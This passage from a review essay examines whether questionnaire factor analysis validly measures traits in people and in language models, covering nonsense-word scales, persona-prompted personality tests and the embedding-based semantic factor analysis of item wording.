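The replies to the open question suggested a simpler explanation. Two judges sorted them into four groups, with very high agreement:

| What "gavagai" meant to the respondent | People | Alpha | Correlation with the intelligence scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 77 | .97 | .94 |
| Personality | 109 | .97 | .65 |
| Something else | 310 | .94 | .43 |
| Nothing | 114 | .55 | .21 |
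| Whole sample | 610 | .92 | .54 |

Parallel analysis found one factor among respondents who had given the word a meaning, whatever that meaning was, and two factors only among the 114 who had given it none. The two-factor structure of the whole sample therefore seems to come from this fifth of respondents.

To examine how those people answered, Arias and colleagues used a random-intercept factor model. For answers that the researcher has not yet flipped, it adds one term to the usual equation:

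x = λf + r + ε

As before, f is the respondent's position on the trait. The new term r is the respondent's habit of answering high or low, which is the same for every item. The loading λ is positive for forward-keyed items and negative for reverse-keyed ones, so the trait moves answers to the two kinds of item in opposite directions, while the habit moves them in the same direction. A researcher can separate the trait from the habit only if the questionnaire contains both kinds of item.

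The trait factor accounted for more than 90% of the common variance among people who read "gavagai" as intelligence or personality, but 31% among those who gave it no meaning. In the latter group, the answering habit accounted for the other 69%. People in this group who agreed that you can change your gavagai also tended to agree that you can't. One of them explained, "I responded all yes". Yet the two-factor model fitted this group's answers perfectly by the usual indices, with a CFI of 1.00 and an RMSEA of 0.

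The 310 people in the "something else" group had no common subject in mind, but their alpha was still .94. *A valid and reliable measure of nothing* lists some of their interpretations, including "grit", "spirituality", "the mojo" and "Gwyneth Paltrow". A high alpha on such similar items requires each person to stick to one interpretation, but people don't have to share the same one.

The correlation of .54 with the intelligence scale is also less impressive than it looks. The four groups' correlations average .49 when weighted by group size, so the overall figure largely blends the results of people who interpreted the word differently. The open question separated those who read the word as intelligence from those who read it as personality, but the usual internal statistics could not have done so, because both groups had one factor and an alpha of .97.

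People reported their interpretation only after they had also answered the intelligence scale. Someone who noticed that the two scales were alike might have decided afterwards that "gavagai" had meant intelligence, which would inflate the .94. Cognitive interviewers can reduce this problem by asking about each item as soon as the respondent has answered it. Carelessness could also explain part of the low alpha in the last group, since inattentive people might both answer erratically and write "no" to an open question. Researchers could test this by checking whether the same 114 people answered the intelligence items consistently. I still expect meaning to explain much of the pattern, because carelessness can't explain why the intelligence and personality groups differed so much in their correlations.

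### Groups of respondents that look like a scale

Maul's Latin items gave people almost nothing to interpret, so private interpretations can't easily explain their answers. Arias and colleagues suspected that respondents had fallen back on habits, such as always choosing the midpoint. To test this, they ran a second study in which 548 people answered three seven-item scales. One scale used real adjectives for extraversion, such as "talkative" and "bold", and another used invented adjectives, such as "cethonit" and "wirington". The third used ordinary statements on unrelated subjects, such as "I am a homebody" and "Advertising insults my intelligence".

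The invented adjectives had an alpha of .89, close to the .91 of the real ones, but they fitted a single factor much better, with a CFI of .99 and an RMSEA of .02, compared with .85 and .15 for the real adjectives. This difference makes sense because "talkative" has more in common with "extraverted" than with "adventurous", and people who understand the words answer accordingly, whereas invented words have no overlaps in meaning to worsen the fit. When the researchers allowed for such overlaps in the real scale, its CFI rose to .96.

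The unrelated statements produced no factor, which shows that factor analysis can return a negative result. But this was an easy test, because the researcher who compiled them had chosen statements that hardly correlated with one another.

Answering habits can produce a factor. Suppose 40% of respondents answer 1 to every item, while the other 60% answer each item at random, with an average of 3 and a variance of 1. Within each group the items are unrelated. In the whole sample, any two items correlate .62, because someone who answers 1 to the first item probably belongs to the group that answers 1 to everything. Seven such items have an alpha of .92 and fit a one-factor model perfectly.

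This happens with any two groups whose answers are unrelated within each group. The covariance between items i and j is then

cov(xᵢ, xⱼ) = π(1 − π)dᵢdⱼ

where π is the share of respondents in the first group and dᵢ is the difference between the groups' average answers to item i. A single factor with a variance of 1 implies a covariance of λᵢλⱼ. If each loading λᵢ equals dᵢ√(π(1 − π)), the two expressions are identical. Correlations alone therefore can't distinguish two types of respondent from a continuous attribute.

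With more than two groups, the match is no longer guaranteed, but it can still occur. Arias and colleagues simulated 200 respondents with four answering styles responding to ten items. Alpha was .87, and a one-factor model fit the data with a CFI of 1.00 and an RMSEA below .01. A second estimation method gave a slightly worse but still good fit.

Latent class analysis can detect such groups because it uses the full pattern of answers. It assumes that respondents belong to a few unordered classes, each with its own probabilities for the answers to each item. In the simulated data, it recovered the four groups and classified 98% of respondents correctly.

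The researchers compared the two kinds of model on the real data using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards fit and penalises extra parameters. Lower values are better. A continuous factor had the lower BIC for the real adjectives (10,063 against 10,464 for three classes), while three classes had the lower BIC for the invented ones (7,701 against 8,749 for the factor). About half of the respondents spread their answers over several options, 41% mostly chose "very inaccurate", and 8% mostly chose the midpoint. Choosing "very inaccurate" may be less of a bias than it seems, because people have some reason to deny that an unknown word such as "cethonit" describes them.

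Another model dropped the assumption that a higher answer indicates more of the attribute. It did worse than the original for the real adjectives but much better for the invented ones, lowering their BIC from 8,749 to 7,645. The answers to the invented words therefore did not reflect an attribute that people simply had more or less of. The case for exactly three classes is weaker, because the three-class model had a slightly higher BIC of 7,701. Arias and colleagues do not insist that classes are the best explanation.

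A sample of language models might divide into similar classes if some models habitually agree and others choose the midpoint. But 25 models would be too few to detect these classes reliably.

### Whether better statistics can replace the question

Arias and colleagues think the mistake is reading a factor as an attribute without testing other explanations, not using factor analysis itself. Their second study supports this view, since a different statistical model exposed the problem. But researchers can compare only the explanations they have thought of. In the first study, one open question showed that people were answering about different things. A better-fitting model of the gavagai answers would not have shown this.

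Tests of measurement invariance are another statistical check. *Measurement Invariance Testing Works* (2024) reports an experiment in which people answered questions about either the meaning of life or the meaning of "gavagai". Treating the two questionnaires as the same scale severely violated invariance, as it should if the groups understood the questions differently.

However, the verdict depends on how strict the test is. In 2022 John Protzko had made the same comparison with 1,500 people and concluded that invariance held. In his data, requiring equal loadings and intercepts lowered the CFI only from .983 to .977, a drop small enough to pass by common rules of thumb. The CFI fell to .922 once the unexplained variances also had to be equal, and the more sensitive chi-square test rejected even equal loadings. So two groups can appear to meet the usual standard for comparing averages even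 when one is answering about a nonsense word, and a comparison between people and language models could pass for the same reason.

Researchers rarely ask respondents what they think the items mean. Wolf (2022), in *Validity and Validation*, cites a review of 283 published tests in which 58% reported a factor analysis and 1.8% reported evidence about response processes. She suggests that statistics are popular partly because they are quicker to collect and summarise, while researchers have few clear standards for reporting what respondents say about an item.

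## Whether model answers show the factors found in people

Psychologists have found similar sets of five or six personality factors in many samples of people. One way to test a questionnaire on language models is to check whether their answers contain the same factors, and the results so far conflict. *Fingerprinting LLMs through Survey Item Factor Correlation* (Münker, 2025) analysed six models' answers to the Humor Style Questionnaire, which covers four ways of using humour. No model's answers separated into these four styles. Subsamples of people gave highly consistent results, so an unstable questionnaire does not explain the failure. But *The use of ChatGPT for personality research* (de Winter, Driessen and Dodou, 2024) found five almost perfect personality factors in GPT-4's answers.

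Much of the disagreement arises because researchers treated different things as a respondent and checked different statistics. The tests from 2023 and 2024 used models that are now several generations old, so they are better evidence about the method than about current models.

### One model answering many times

The simplest design treats a model as a population and each run as a person drawn from it. Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables*, collected 401 sets of answers from each of three OpenAI models and compared the usable ones with the answers of 365 people in the UK. Each prompt contained all the items and no persona, and the runs differed only by chance and temperature setting.

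The two questionnaires were the HEXACO-60 and the Dark Side of Humanity Scale. The HEXACO-60 has ten items for each of six dimensions, which resemble the Big Five but add Honesty-Humility and have Emotionality instead of Neuroticism. The Dark Side of Humanity Scale has 42 items about traits such as psychopathy and cruelty.

GPT-4 Turbo's answers could not be factor-analysed because it answered some items identically in every run, and an item that never varies has no correlations with other items. The answers of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 to the dark-traits scale failed a standard check of whether items share enough variance to form factors. On the HEXACO-60, the expected six-factor structure fitted people's answers only moderately well (CFI .75, RMSEA .07). For GPT-4, the estimation did not converge. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, it produced between-factor correlations above 1, which are impossible. In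 the exploratory analyses, the first factor in both models consisted almost entirely of reverse-keyed items, so it probably reflected the direction of the wording. Repeating the analysis at ten fixed temperatures did not produce a sensible structure either.

Average scores alone can mislead. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored higher than people on Sadistic Cruelty, which could suggest a safety problem, but its cruelty scores rose with its Honesty-Humility scores (r = .40), whereas in people the two were negatively related (r = −.33). GPT-4's correlation was negative, as in people (r = −.22), and a researcher might have taken this as a sign that the questionnaires worked, even though the factors in its answers were incoherent.

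Peereboom and colleagues suggest that these personality traits may not exist in language models. Their design can't really support this, because a disposition that stays the same in every run produces no factor. GPT-4 Turbo answered "not at all like me" to every cruelty item in all 401 runs. A firm aversion to cruelty could produce that result, and so could training to reject anything that sounds cruel. Factor analysis can't distinguish between these explanations. The researchers acknowledge that their method assumes a model is like a population, and that they could not estimate the factors if it is more like an individual.

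### One model playing many characters

Persona prompting gives the analysis more variation. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, first posted in 2023, Tom Sühr and three colleagues gave the 60-item BFI-2 to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. Each model answered as 100 characters, one of them a vegan who practises yoga and works in marketing. In people, a principal component analysis of the BFI-2 finds five components, each with its own items, and the reverse-keyed items load in the opposite direction. None of the models showed this pattern, whether the researchers asked the items separately or in one conversation. GPT-4 was the only model whose answers partly separated forward-keyed from reverse-keyed items.

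The models' answers had high internal consistency even though they fit the human factor structure poorly. When the researchers presented the items in a single conversation, alpha averaged .94 for Llama 2 and .92 for GPT-4, compared with .87 for people. When they fitted one factor to each dimension, the fit was very poor for Llama 2, with an average CFI of .49 and an RMSEA of .65. GPT-4 did about as well as people (CFI .78 against .79), though neither result was acceptable. When the researchers divided each dimension into its three facets, which are narrower traits such as Sociability within Extraversion, the CFI rose to .90 for people and fell to .55 for GPT-4.

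The researchers also gave the models a 50-item questionnaire without personas and compared the answers with those of about a million people. Once scores on the reverse-keyed items are flipped, their average should be similar to that of the forward-keyed items. A respondent who strongly agrees with everything would have a gap of 4 points between the two averages. The gap was close to zero for the average person, 0.6 for GPT-4, and 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. GPT-4's gap was larger than that of 89% of people.

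Petrov, Serapio-García and Rentfrow (2024), in *Limited ability of LLMs to simulate human psychological behaviours*, tested whether the kind of persona matters. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the 44-item Big Five Inventory and eight related tests. In one set of 150 personas, each was a few random sentences about a person. In another set of 1,000, each listed the age, sex, education, income and similar details of a real person who had answered a BBC survey. With the random sentences, every GPT-4 scale had an alpha of at least .70, and GPT-4's Big Five scores correlated with the related tests roughly as expected. With the demographic details, only 4 of GPT-4's 13 scales reached .70.

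Neither kind of persona produced the human factor structure. The confirmatory analysis failed for GPT-4 with demographic personas. With random-sentence personas, most of GPT-4's loadings resembled people's, but only one Neuroticism loading reached .40.

The factor model fitted to answers from GPT-3.5 with demographic personas had an RMSEA of .06, the same as for the human data, even though most of its loadings were below .50. When items hardly correlate, even a wrong factor structure leaves only small discrepancies, so the fit looks good. Statisticians call this the reliability paradox. A second index, similar to the CFI, showed a worse fit for GPT-3.5 (.57) than for people (.75).

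The poor results with demographic personas are weaker evidence against the models than they seem. Age and income predict personality only weakly, as Petrov and colleagues point out. A model given little else about the characters has hardly any basis for making one more anxious than another, and even an ideal predictor would give similar answers for all of them.

De Winter and his co-authors had GPT-4 write 2,000 characters, such as a 24-year-old graphic designer who always has her sketchbook at hand. A later version of GPT-4 then rated each character ten times on a ten-item questionnaire with two items per dimension, and the researchers averaged the ratings. Every item had a loading of at least .84 in absolute value on its own component and no more than .21 on any other.

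This result is weaker than it sounds because the two items for a dimension are often near opposites, such as "is reserved" and "is outgoing, sociable". The model could produce five components just by treating the items in each pair as opposites and the five pairs as separate subjects. Averaging ten ratings also removed most of the noise.

GPT-4 did worse on the correlations between dimensions, which were a harder test. Its extraverted characters tended to be less conscientious than its introverted ones (r = −.26), while published studies of people report a correlation of .21. The extraverted characters also tended to be much more psychopathic (r = .50, compared with .01 in people).

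*Applying Psychometrics to Large Language Model Simulated Populations* (Mercer, Martin and Swatton, 2025) used adjectives instead of questionnaire items. It repeated the 2004 study behind the HEXACO, in which 310 people rated themselves on 1,710 adjectives, but replaced the people with 310 characters written by GPT-4. The characters' occupations roughly matched the census for England and Wales. GPT-4 then rated the adjectives in the role of each character.

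A six-factor solution contained clear factors for dishonesty, introversion and disagreeableness, but none for Conscientiousness or Emotionality. A ten-factor solution had factors matching all six HEXACO dimensions, with Emotionality split into three factors covering masculinity and femininity, sentimentality, and anxiety.

Mercer and colleagues preferred ten factors because this solution had the highest average alpha, .73. That criterion may be unreliable here, because several factors in the smaller solutions had negative alphas, which is odd for adjectives that load strongly on the same factor. Perhaps the researchers did not reverse-score one adjective in opposite pairs, such as "messy" and "overneat", before calculating alpha. If so, the criterion favoured factors whose adjectives all load in the same direction.

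### The best evidence for valid scores

Serapio-García and colleagues still make the strongest case for personality scores in language models in *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, whose peer-reviewed version appeared in 2025. They tested 18 models and counted a trait as validly reproduced only if a model's answers passed every reliability and validity check.

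One check tested whether the questionnaires distinguished the five dimensions. If a model gives some characters good marks on everything and others bad marks, the Extraversion scores from two questionnaires will correlate strongly, but so will Extraversion and Agreeableness. The researchers therefore required correlations between matching scales to exceed those between non-matching scales by at least .40 on average. Five of the 18 models met this threshold, including the largest PaLM model (.51) and GPT-4o (.48). The gap for GPT-3.5 Turbo was only .28, although its matching scales correlated .84, so its non-matching scales must have correlated about .56 on average, ignoring the sign.

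In another experiment, the researchers instructed models to show one dimension at one of nine levels, using adjectives such as "silent" and "talkative" with qualifiers such as "a bit" and "extremely". For 11 of the 12 models, the scores closely followed the instructed level, with average rank correlations of at least .80.

On the causal view of validity, this second experiment matters more. When the researchers changed the personality a model was supposed to portray, its scores changed too. The questionnaire therefore measures how extraverted the portrayed character is. A company could use it to check whether its chatbot follows an instruction to be outgoing, without assuming that the underlying model has any lasting disposition.

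The correlations between questionnaires are harder to interpret. The 1,250 simulated respondents came from only 50 biographies, and each respondent kept the same instruction and answer format for both questionnaires. If lettered options make a model agree more often than numbered ones, they will do so on both questionnaires. Reversing the scores of reverse-keyed items removes only part of this effect unless each scale has as many reverse-keyed items as regular ones.

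Serapio-García also co-wrote the 2024 study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which used a similar prompt. In that study, GPT-4 with random-sentence personas passed the checks on reliability and relations with other tests but failed the check on factor structure. The optimistic and pessimistic findings are therefore compatible, because a model's total scores can behave sensibly even when its answers to individual items do not relate to one another as people's do.

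### Consistent items, poor fit

Wang, Zou and colleagues show in *Not Yet* how large this discrepancy can be. They gave the BFI-2 and the HEXACO-100 to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3. Each model answered each questionnaire once with each of 300 short biographies and once with each of 300 adjective prompts adapted from Serapio-García's method, giving six sets of about 300 respondents per questionnaire. They compared these with answers from 1,559 people on the BFI-2 and 7,204 on the HEXACO-100.

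The table shows the BFI-2 results, with alpha as a range across the five dimensions and congruence with the human factors as the lowest of the five values. The fourth column is the average correlation between scores on different dimensions, ignoring the sign.

| Respondents | Alpha | Lowest congruence | Correlation between dimensions | CFI | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | .86–.95 | – | .28 | .85 | .12 |
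| GPT-3.5, biographies | .67–.85 | .98 | .35 | .86 | .10 |
| GPT-3.5, adjectives | .89–.94 | .96 | .41 | .73 | .24 |
| GPT-4, biographies | .83–.88 | .96 | .36 | .77 | .15 |
| GPT-4, adjectives | .94–.97 | .99 | .57 | .74 | .27 |
| Llama 3, biographies | .89–.94 | .98 | .35 | .78 | .19 |
| Llama 3, adjectives | .92–.97 | .99 | .62 | .72 | .28 |

With adjective prompts, GPT-4's answers fit the five-factor structure very poorly, even though they looked like an excellent match for people's answers when judged by alphas and congruences alone.

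The congruences are so high partly because Wang and colleagues analysed facet scores, which left only three loadings to compare for each factor, and these were nearly always positive. If the loadings were .9, .8 and .7 in people and .6, .8 and .9 in a model, the facet with the strongest loading in people would have the weakest in the model. The congruence would still be .97, above the usual threshold for calling two factors the same.

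*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) tested 37 models as simulated survey respondents and checked for this problem by shuffling the items and recalculating the congruence. A congruence of .85 or more normally counts as a good match, but on a questionnaire about engagement at work, 10 of the 37 models did no better than shuffled items could.

The fit is poor partly because the dimensions correlate more strongly in the models' answers than in people's, especially with adjective prompts. The dimensions are therefore less distinct in the models, although Wang and colleagues describe them as more distinct. Facets also correlate more strongly. For GPT-3.5 with adjective prompts, the estimated correlation between Sociability and Assertiveness was 1.09, compared with .59 in people.

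The prompts may partly explain this result. A character described as "extremely friendly, extremely energetic, extremely assertive, extremely bold, and extremely active" is equally extreme on every facet listed, and the model has to fill in every trait outside Extraversion.

Some of the misfit may also come from the precision of the models' answers, which were given at temperature 0 and had almost no random noise. When items correlate strongly, a small error in the structure leaves a large discrepancy, which is the reliability paradox in reverse. GPT-3.5 with biographies had the lowest alphas in the table and the best fit, slightly better than people's. That fit doesn't count in the model's favor, because its alpha for Intellectual Curiosity was .23 and its loadings for Trust ran in the opposite direction from people's, with a congruence of −.84.

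The models did worse on the HEXACO-100. The six-factor structure had a CFI of .76 in people and between .58 and .66 in five of the model sets, and it could not be estimated in the sixth. Honesty-Humility and Emotionality correlated slightly negatively in people but positively in all six sets. Wang and colleagues suspect that the training data contained less about the HEXACO than about the older Big Five. The result for the dark-traits scale fits this explanation, since that scale was published after the training data for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 ended. However, models also answer items about cruelty almost uniformly, which would prevent clear factors even if the training data had covered the scale.

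Newer work finds the same merging of dimensions. In *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), the median correlation between items was .36 for generative language models and .22 for people. A single component accounted for a median of 49% of the variance in the models' answers, compared with 28% in people's. The models' alphas were also higher (.88 compared with .81), which is a symptom of the problem here because items about different things correlate almost as if they were about the same thing. *Plausible but Not Valid* found that the typical model's answers to an item varied only about half as much as people's.

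Some of the models' groupings are reasonable readings of the items. *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines* (2025) factor-analysed models' answers to a questionnaire about how students learn. Claude's answers put study strategies, self-regulation and interest in the material into one factor, perhaps because all three concern understanding and remembering. Gemini's answers grouped an item about having trouble picking out the main points of a text with test anxiety. The item is meant to be a reverse-keyed measure of study strategies, but a student who struggles to follow a text may well be anxious about exams. The results for three other models are harder to defend, because their answers did not group reverse-keyed items with the intended dimension at all.

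### Different models as respondents

When each row of the data is a different language model, the main factors look quite unlike the human ones. For *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026), Plisiecki and colleagues asked 50 models each item in a separate request. They kept the temperature at 1 because random noise would tend to weaken the correlations between items, so finding a strong shared dimension despite the noise is more convincing. The dimension they found, the Pinocchio Axis, concerns whether a model presents itself as having experiences. It has no obvious counterpart among the Big Five, and neither does Verbosity, one of the five factors in Contreras's study of 25 models.

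This does not contradict the studies that used characters, because the differences between models come from training, not from the prompts that distinguish characters. Nearly all of the characters are human, so a dimension about whether the respondent has experiences at all is unlikely to show up in their answers. Models without personas differ so little on the Big Five, as Zierahn and colleagues found, that a human-like structure would be hard to detect among them. The same model could therefore contribute to a five-factor structure when it plays characters and to a completely different one when researchers compare it with other models.

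### What a mismatch shows

If the loadings differ between people and models, the scores don't mean the same thing in both. GPT-3.5 Turbo's high cruelty score then can't show whether it is crueller than the average person. Researchers can draw this conclusion without deciding whether models have traits. In most of these studies, they could not begin the formal invariance tests because the factor structure did not fit the models' answers.

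Concluding that models have no dispositions is a much bigger step, because factor structures differ between human samples too. In some studies of personality adjectives in Hungarian and Italian, a factor related to honesty took the place of Openness, but nobody concluded that the participants lacked personalities. The 365 British people in the study by Peereboom and colleagues produced seven factors on a questionnaire designed for six. Models might also have dispositions that human questionnaires don't cover. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* explicitly leaves this possibility open, although it says that models probably lack human personality traits.

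Repeated failures count against the specific claim that models have the human traits and that these traits cause their answers in the same way as in people. But the failures must be worse than those in human data under the same analysis, because several of the human samples above also missed the usual thresholds.

### What a match shows

A model that recognises what a questionnaire item measures can answer related items consistently without having the trait. Similarly, if a novelist filled in a questionnaire for 2,000 characters, factor analysis of the answers would probably produce something like the Big Five. Those factors would reflect what the novelist knows about people, and would not show whether the novelist is extraverted. Models have much of the relevant knowledge. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) gave models an item and the definition of a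 construct and asked whether the item measured that construct. The models' average F1 score, which penalises both missed matches and false ones, was between .69 and .83 depending on the questionnaire.

De Winter and his co-authors considered a cruder version of this worry, that GPT-4 had memorised stereotypical answers to a well-known questionnaire. They reply that memorisation cannot explain correlations between traits measured by separate questionnaires in independent prompts, such as extraversion and sensation seeking. This is a good reply, but a model could produce the same correlations by inferring from a description what sort of person the character is.

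Mercer and colleagues provide the best evidence that such scores reflect the character a model is playing. They gave the HEXACO-100 to several models playing the same 310 characters and compared the scores with the factors from GPT-4's adjective ratings. The mean absolute correlation with those factors was .77 for GPT-4's own questionnaire scores and .75 for scores from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a different company's model. If the scores mainly reflected GPT-4's own dispositions, the correlation should have fallen more when Claude replaced it.

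Changing the characters, by contrast, affected whether an honesty factor appeared. In an earlier population, GPT-4 tended to give characters only mild faults, such as poor time management, and there was no honesty factor. After the researchers corrected this, dishonesty was often the first factor. De Winter's team also found that using film-like characters, including Indiana Jones and Ellen Ripley, made the five components clearer but changed the correlations between traits.

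A defender of trait claims could reply that a chatbot's usual manner is also a character, which it learned to play during training. If questionnaires can measure how extraverted an invented graphic designer is, perhaps they can also measure this default character. This argument may be right, and it is a better reason to take the scores seriously than the factors alone. But factors computed across invented characters do not show where the default character stands on those dimensions, or whether it stays there from one conversation to the next.

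## How item wording alone can produce factors

A language model that plays a character can often infer the character's answer to one item from what it already knows about the character. Some of these inferences require no knowledge of people. Someone who rates "Today is Monday" as very true will almost certainly rate "Tomorrow is Tuesday" the same way, because the second statement follows from the first. The example comes from *Predicting Survey Responses* (Arnulf, Larsen and colleagues, 2014), which proposes a semantic theory of survey response, in which answers to many items correlate mainly because the items overlap in meaning. An employee who agrees with "I like to work here" will probably also agree with "I do not want to quit this job", and a researcher could mistake that correlation for a discovery about what keeps people in their jobs.

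The theory does not predict whether a respondent will start with high or low ratings. But once someone has rated a few items, the meaning of those items limits which ratings make sense for the rest. Arnulf, Olsson and Nimon (2024), in *Measuring the menu, not the food*, report that the first four or five answers to a leadership questionnaire predicted the next 40 fairly precisely. A system could therefore produce factors that look human if it encoded which statements go together and something made it start high for one respondent and low for another. In persona studies, the character description does this.

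### Factor analysis without respondents

Researchers can measure how much structure the wording contains by factor-analysing the text of the items. An embedding model, which is a language model, converts each item into a list of numbers called an embedding. Sentences with similar meanings get similar embeddings. Similarity is usually measured by the cosine, which is the formula for Tucker's congruence applied to embeddings instead of loadings. It equals 1 if the two lists are proportional and 0 if they are orthogonal. Researchers then factor-analyse the table of cosines for all pairs of items, as they would ordinarily do with a table of correlations.

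Real embeddings contain thousands of numbers with no obvious interpretation. Suppose there were only three: how much a sentence concerns talking, how much it concerns worry, and whether it affirms something (1) or denies it (−1). The table gives such embeddings for four items, two of them reverse-keyed. It also shows the loadings from two principal component analyses, one of the cosines between the embeddings and one of people's answers, assuming that answers to opposite items correlate −.60 and that talking and worry are unrelated.

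| Item | Embedding | Talking (wording) | Worry (wording) | Talking (answers) | Worry (answers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I talk a lot | (2, 0, 1) | .89 | 0 | .89 | 0 |
| I don't talk a lot | (2, 0, −1) | .89 | 0 | −.89 | 0 |
| I worry a lot | (0, 2, 1) | 0 | .89 | 0 | .89 |
| I don't worry much | (0, 2, −1) | 0 | .89 | 0 | −.89 |

For the first two items, multiplying the matching numbers and adding the products gives 4 + 0 − 1 = 3. The squared numbers in each embedding add up to 5, so the cosine is 3 / 5 = .60. The cosine between items on different topics is .20 or −.20. The matrix of cosines has eigenvalues of 1.6, 1.6, .8 and 0. The two largest components correspond to the topics. The third separates affirmations from denials, and an analyst who keeps only two components discards it.

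Grouping the items by wording puts the right ones together, but it also makes "I talk a lot" and "I don't talk a lot" look nearly identical, because they share a topic and differ only in the negation. If the researcher reverse-scores people's answers, the minus signs disappear and the loadings from the answers exactly match those from the wording. The wording of four sentences is then enough to reproduce the human factors, without any respondent who could talk or worry.

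Reversing an item's embedding, the way a scorer reverses an answer, doesn't fix the problem with opposites. Changing every sign turns (2, 0, −1) into (−2, 0, 1), which corrects the denial but also reverses the topic. The reversed embedding has a cosine of −.60 with "I talk a lot", whereas the reverse-scored answers correlate +.60 with the answers to that item.

### How much wording predicts

Arnulf and colleagues tested their theory on three Norwegian workplace surveys with 255 to 1,649 respondents. They used two text-analysis methods that predate modern embeddings. Semantic similarity explained 79%, 53% and 47% of the variance in the correlations between items. They also computed Cronbach's alpha from the text alone, and 11 of the 12 leadership scales had values between .77 and .90, so item wording can produce high internal consistency without any answers.

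These figures are somewhat generous because the researchers fitted the regressions to the same correlations they were explaining. For two leadership scales, they also supplied the minus signs from theory, since their methods scored "It is raining" and "It is not raining" as very similar. The explained variance rose to between 68% and 87% when they added information about which scales the items came from. They note that the predicted averages then matched the observed ones exactly, but a regression with a separate term for each pairing of scales does this automatically.

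The theory failed on a 60-item Big Five personality questionnaire answered by 5,332 students. Semantic similarity explained 0.4% of the variance in the correlations, although the usual five factors were clearly visible in the answers. Arnulf and colleagues had expected a weak result because personality questionnaires deliberately sample a wide range of behaviour. At the time this was good evidence that human personality factors reflect much more than wording, but better language models have since weakened that evidence.

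In *Language models accurately infer correlations between psychological items and scales*, Hommel and Arslan (2025) started with an ordinary embedding model, which gave "I am the life of the party" a cosine of .35 with "I keep in the background" and .32 with "I make friends easily". They trained it first on about 570,000 sentence pairs, so that contradictory sentences would get negative cosines, and then on correlations between people's answers to survey items. In a preregistered test, 387 people answered up to 246 new items from many areas of psychology. The model's predictions correlated .59 with the observed correlations between single items and .84 with those between scales. Scales are easier to predict because errors about single items partly cancel out.

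This shows how much a system can learn about human answers from text, which is the relevant question for chatbots, but not how much of the structure comes from meaning alone, since the model had been trained on human answers. Without that training, the figures were .33 and .50. Accuracy also varied by topic, from .75 for pairs of items about work to .34 for pairs of attitude items. Wording therefore explains correlations between attitude items less well than correlations between items about work.

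### The Big Five without respondents

In *semanticfa*, Yanitski and Westbury (2026) factored embeddings of the items in a 50-item Big Five questionnaire and compared the results with the factors in 874,434 people's answers. The congruence was .92 for Openness, .84 for Conscientiousness, .80 for Neuroticism, .64 for Extraversion and .52 for Agreeableness. By the usual benchmarks, only Openness was even fairly similar, but the embedding factors were derived without any answers.

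Nine of the ten Extraversion items and five of the ten Agreeableness items fell into two mixed factors. One grouped statements about sociability and warmth. The other consisted of ten reverse-keyed items from four dimensions, including "I don't talk a lot" and "I am not interested in abstract ideas", which have little in common except their negative phrasing. Peereboom and colleagues found a factor in GPT models' answers that consisted almost entirely of reverse-keyed items. A habit of agreeing could produce such a factor, but the similarity of negated sentences might also contribute.

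The next table shows how Yanitski and Westbury's cosines compare with the correlations between people's answers before reverse-scoring.

| Pair of items | Number of pairs | Average cosine | Average correlation in people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same dimension, keyed alike | 115 | .71 | .39 |
| Same dimension, keyed in opposite directions | 110 | .58 | −.34 |
| Different dimensions | 1,000 | .57 | .02 |

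All the cosines were positive, because the embeddings of nearly all sentences have some features in common. People answered items with opposite meanings in opposite directions, but the cosines for these items were about the same as for unrelated items. This is one reason that, across all pairs, the cosines correlated only .46 with the correlations between people's answers. Reversing the embeddings of reverse-keyed items made the match worse, as in the four-item example. Agreement with people's reverse-scored answers fell from .43 to .14.

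Another type of language model processes two sentences together and estimates whether one contradicts the other. It scored "I am the life of the party" and "I don't talk a lot" at −1.00, while the cosine similarity of their embeddings was .63. Its scores agreed better than the cosines with the correlations between people's answers (r = .56). Chatbots also process whole prompts, so embeddings probably underestimate how much structure a chatbot could get from the wording.

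Other features of the study may lead it to overstate the effect of wording. Yanitski and Westbury used the largest of three embedding models because it was the only one for which their two main rules for choosing the number of factors both gave five. The questionnaire and its scoring key are also on public websites, so the model may have learned from the key which items belong together. It mixed Extraversion with Agreeableness, so it had not fully memorised the key, but it may have memorised part of it. Results also vary with the material. When *Deep Lexical Hypothesis* extracted personality structure from how language models treat adjectives, it recovered Neuroticism and Openness only weakly, while both were among the three best-recovered dimensions in the 50-item questionnaire.

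### Shared words and shared meaning

Two items can have similar embeddings because they use the same words. In Hommel and Arslan's untrained model, "I often feel blue" was about as similar to "I often forget to put things back in their proper place" as to another item about depression, apparently because of the word "often". If shared words produced most of the structure, researchers could remove it by rewriting the items.

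Feng, Shafiei and colleagues (2026), in *When Respondents Are Scarce*, tested this with three questionnaires: a survey about industrial parks, a survey of US federal employees and a test of vocational interests. They had a language model write 30 paraphrases of each item without the questionnaire's stock phrases, then averaged the embeddings of the paraphrases. For both the original and the paraphrased items, they calculated

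contrast = (average similarity within factors − average similarity between factors) / standard deviation of all similarities

where "factors" means the groups that the questionnaire's designers intended. They also predicted similarity from surface features, such as shared words and sentence length, and removed that part statistically. The structure persisted in all three questionnaires after these controls, so repeated phrases can't be its only source.

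Feng and colleagues treat this structure as an expectation to combine with real answers. Across the three questionnaires, 50 respondents plus the expectation estimated the loadings about as precisely as 70 to 82 respondents would alone. The expectation also incorporated the designers' assignment of items to factors, so the gain doesn't come from wording alone.

### Predicting one questionnaire from another

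Similar meaning can't easily explain why loneliness correlates with life satisfaction, or empathy with mood. Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026), in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, tested whether models reproduce such relationships. They had 272 Taiwanese students' answers to seven questionnaires on empathy, mood, peace of mind, the Big Five, views of the self, life satisfaction and loneliness. They showed a model one student's answers to one questionnaire and asked it to answer the other six as that student would, using each questionnaire in turn as the starting point. They tested 14 versions of the open models Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, all with 14 billion parameters or fewer.

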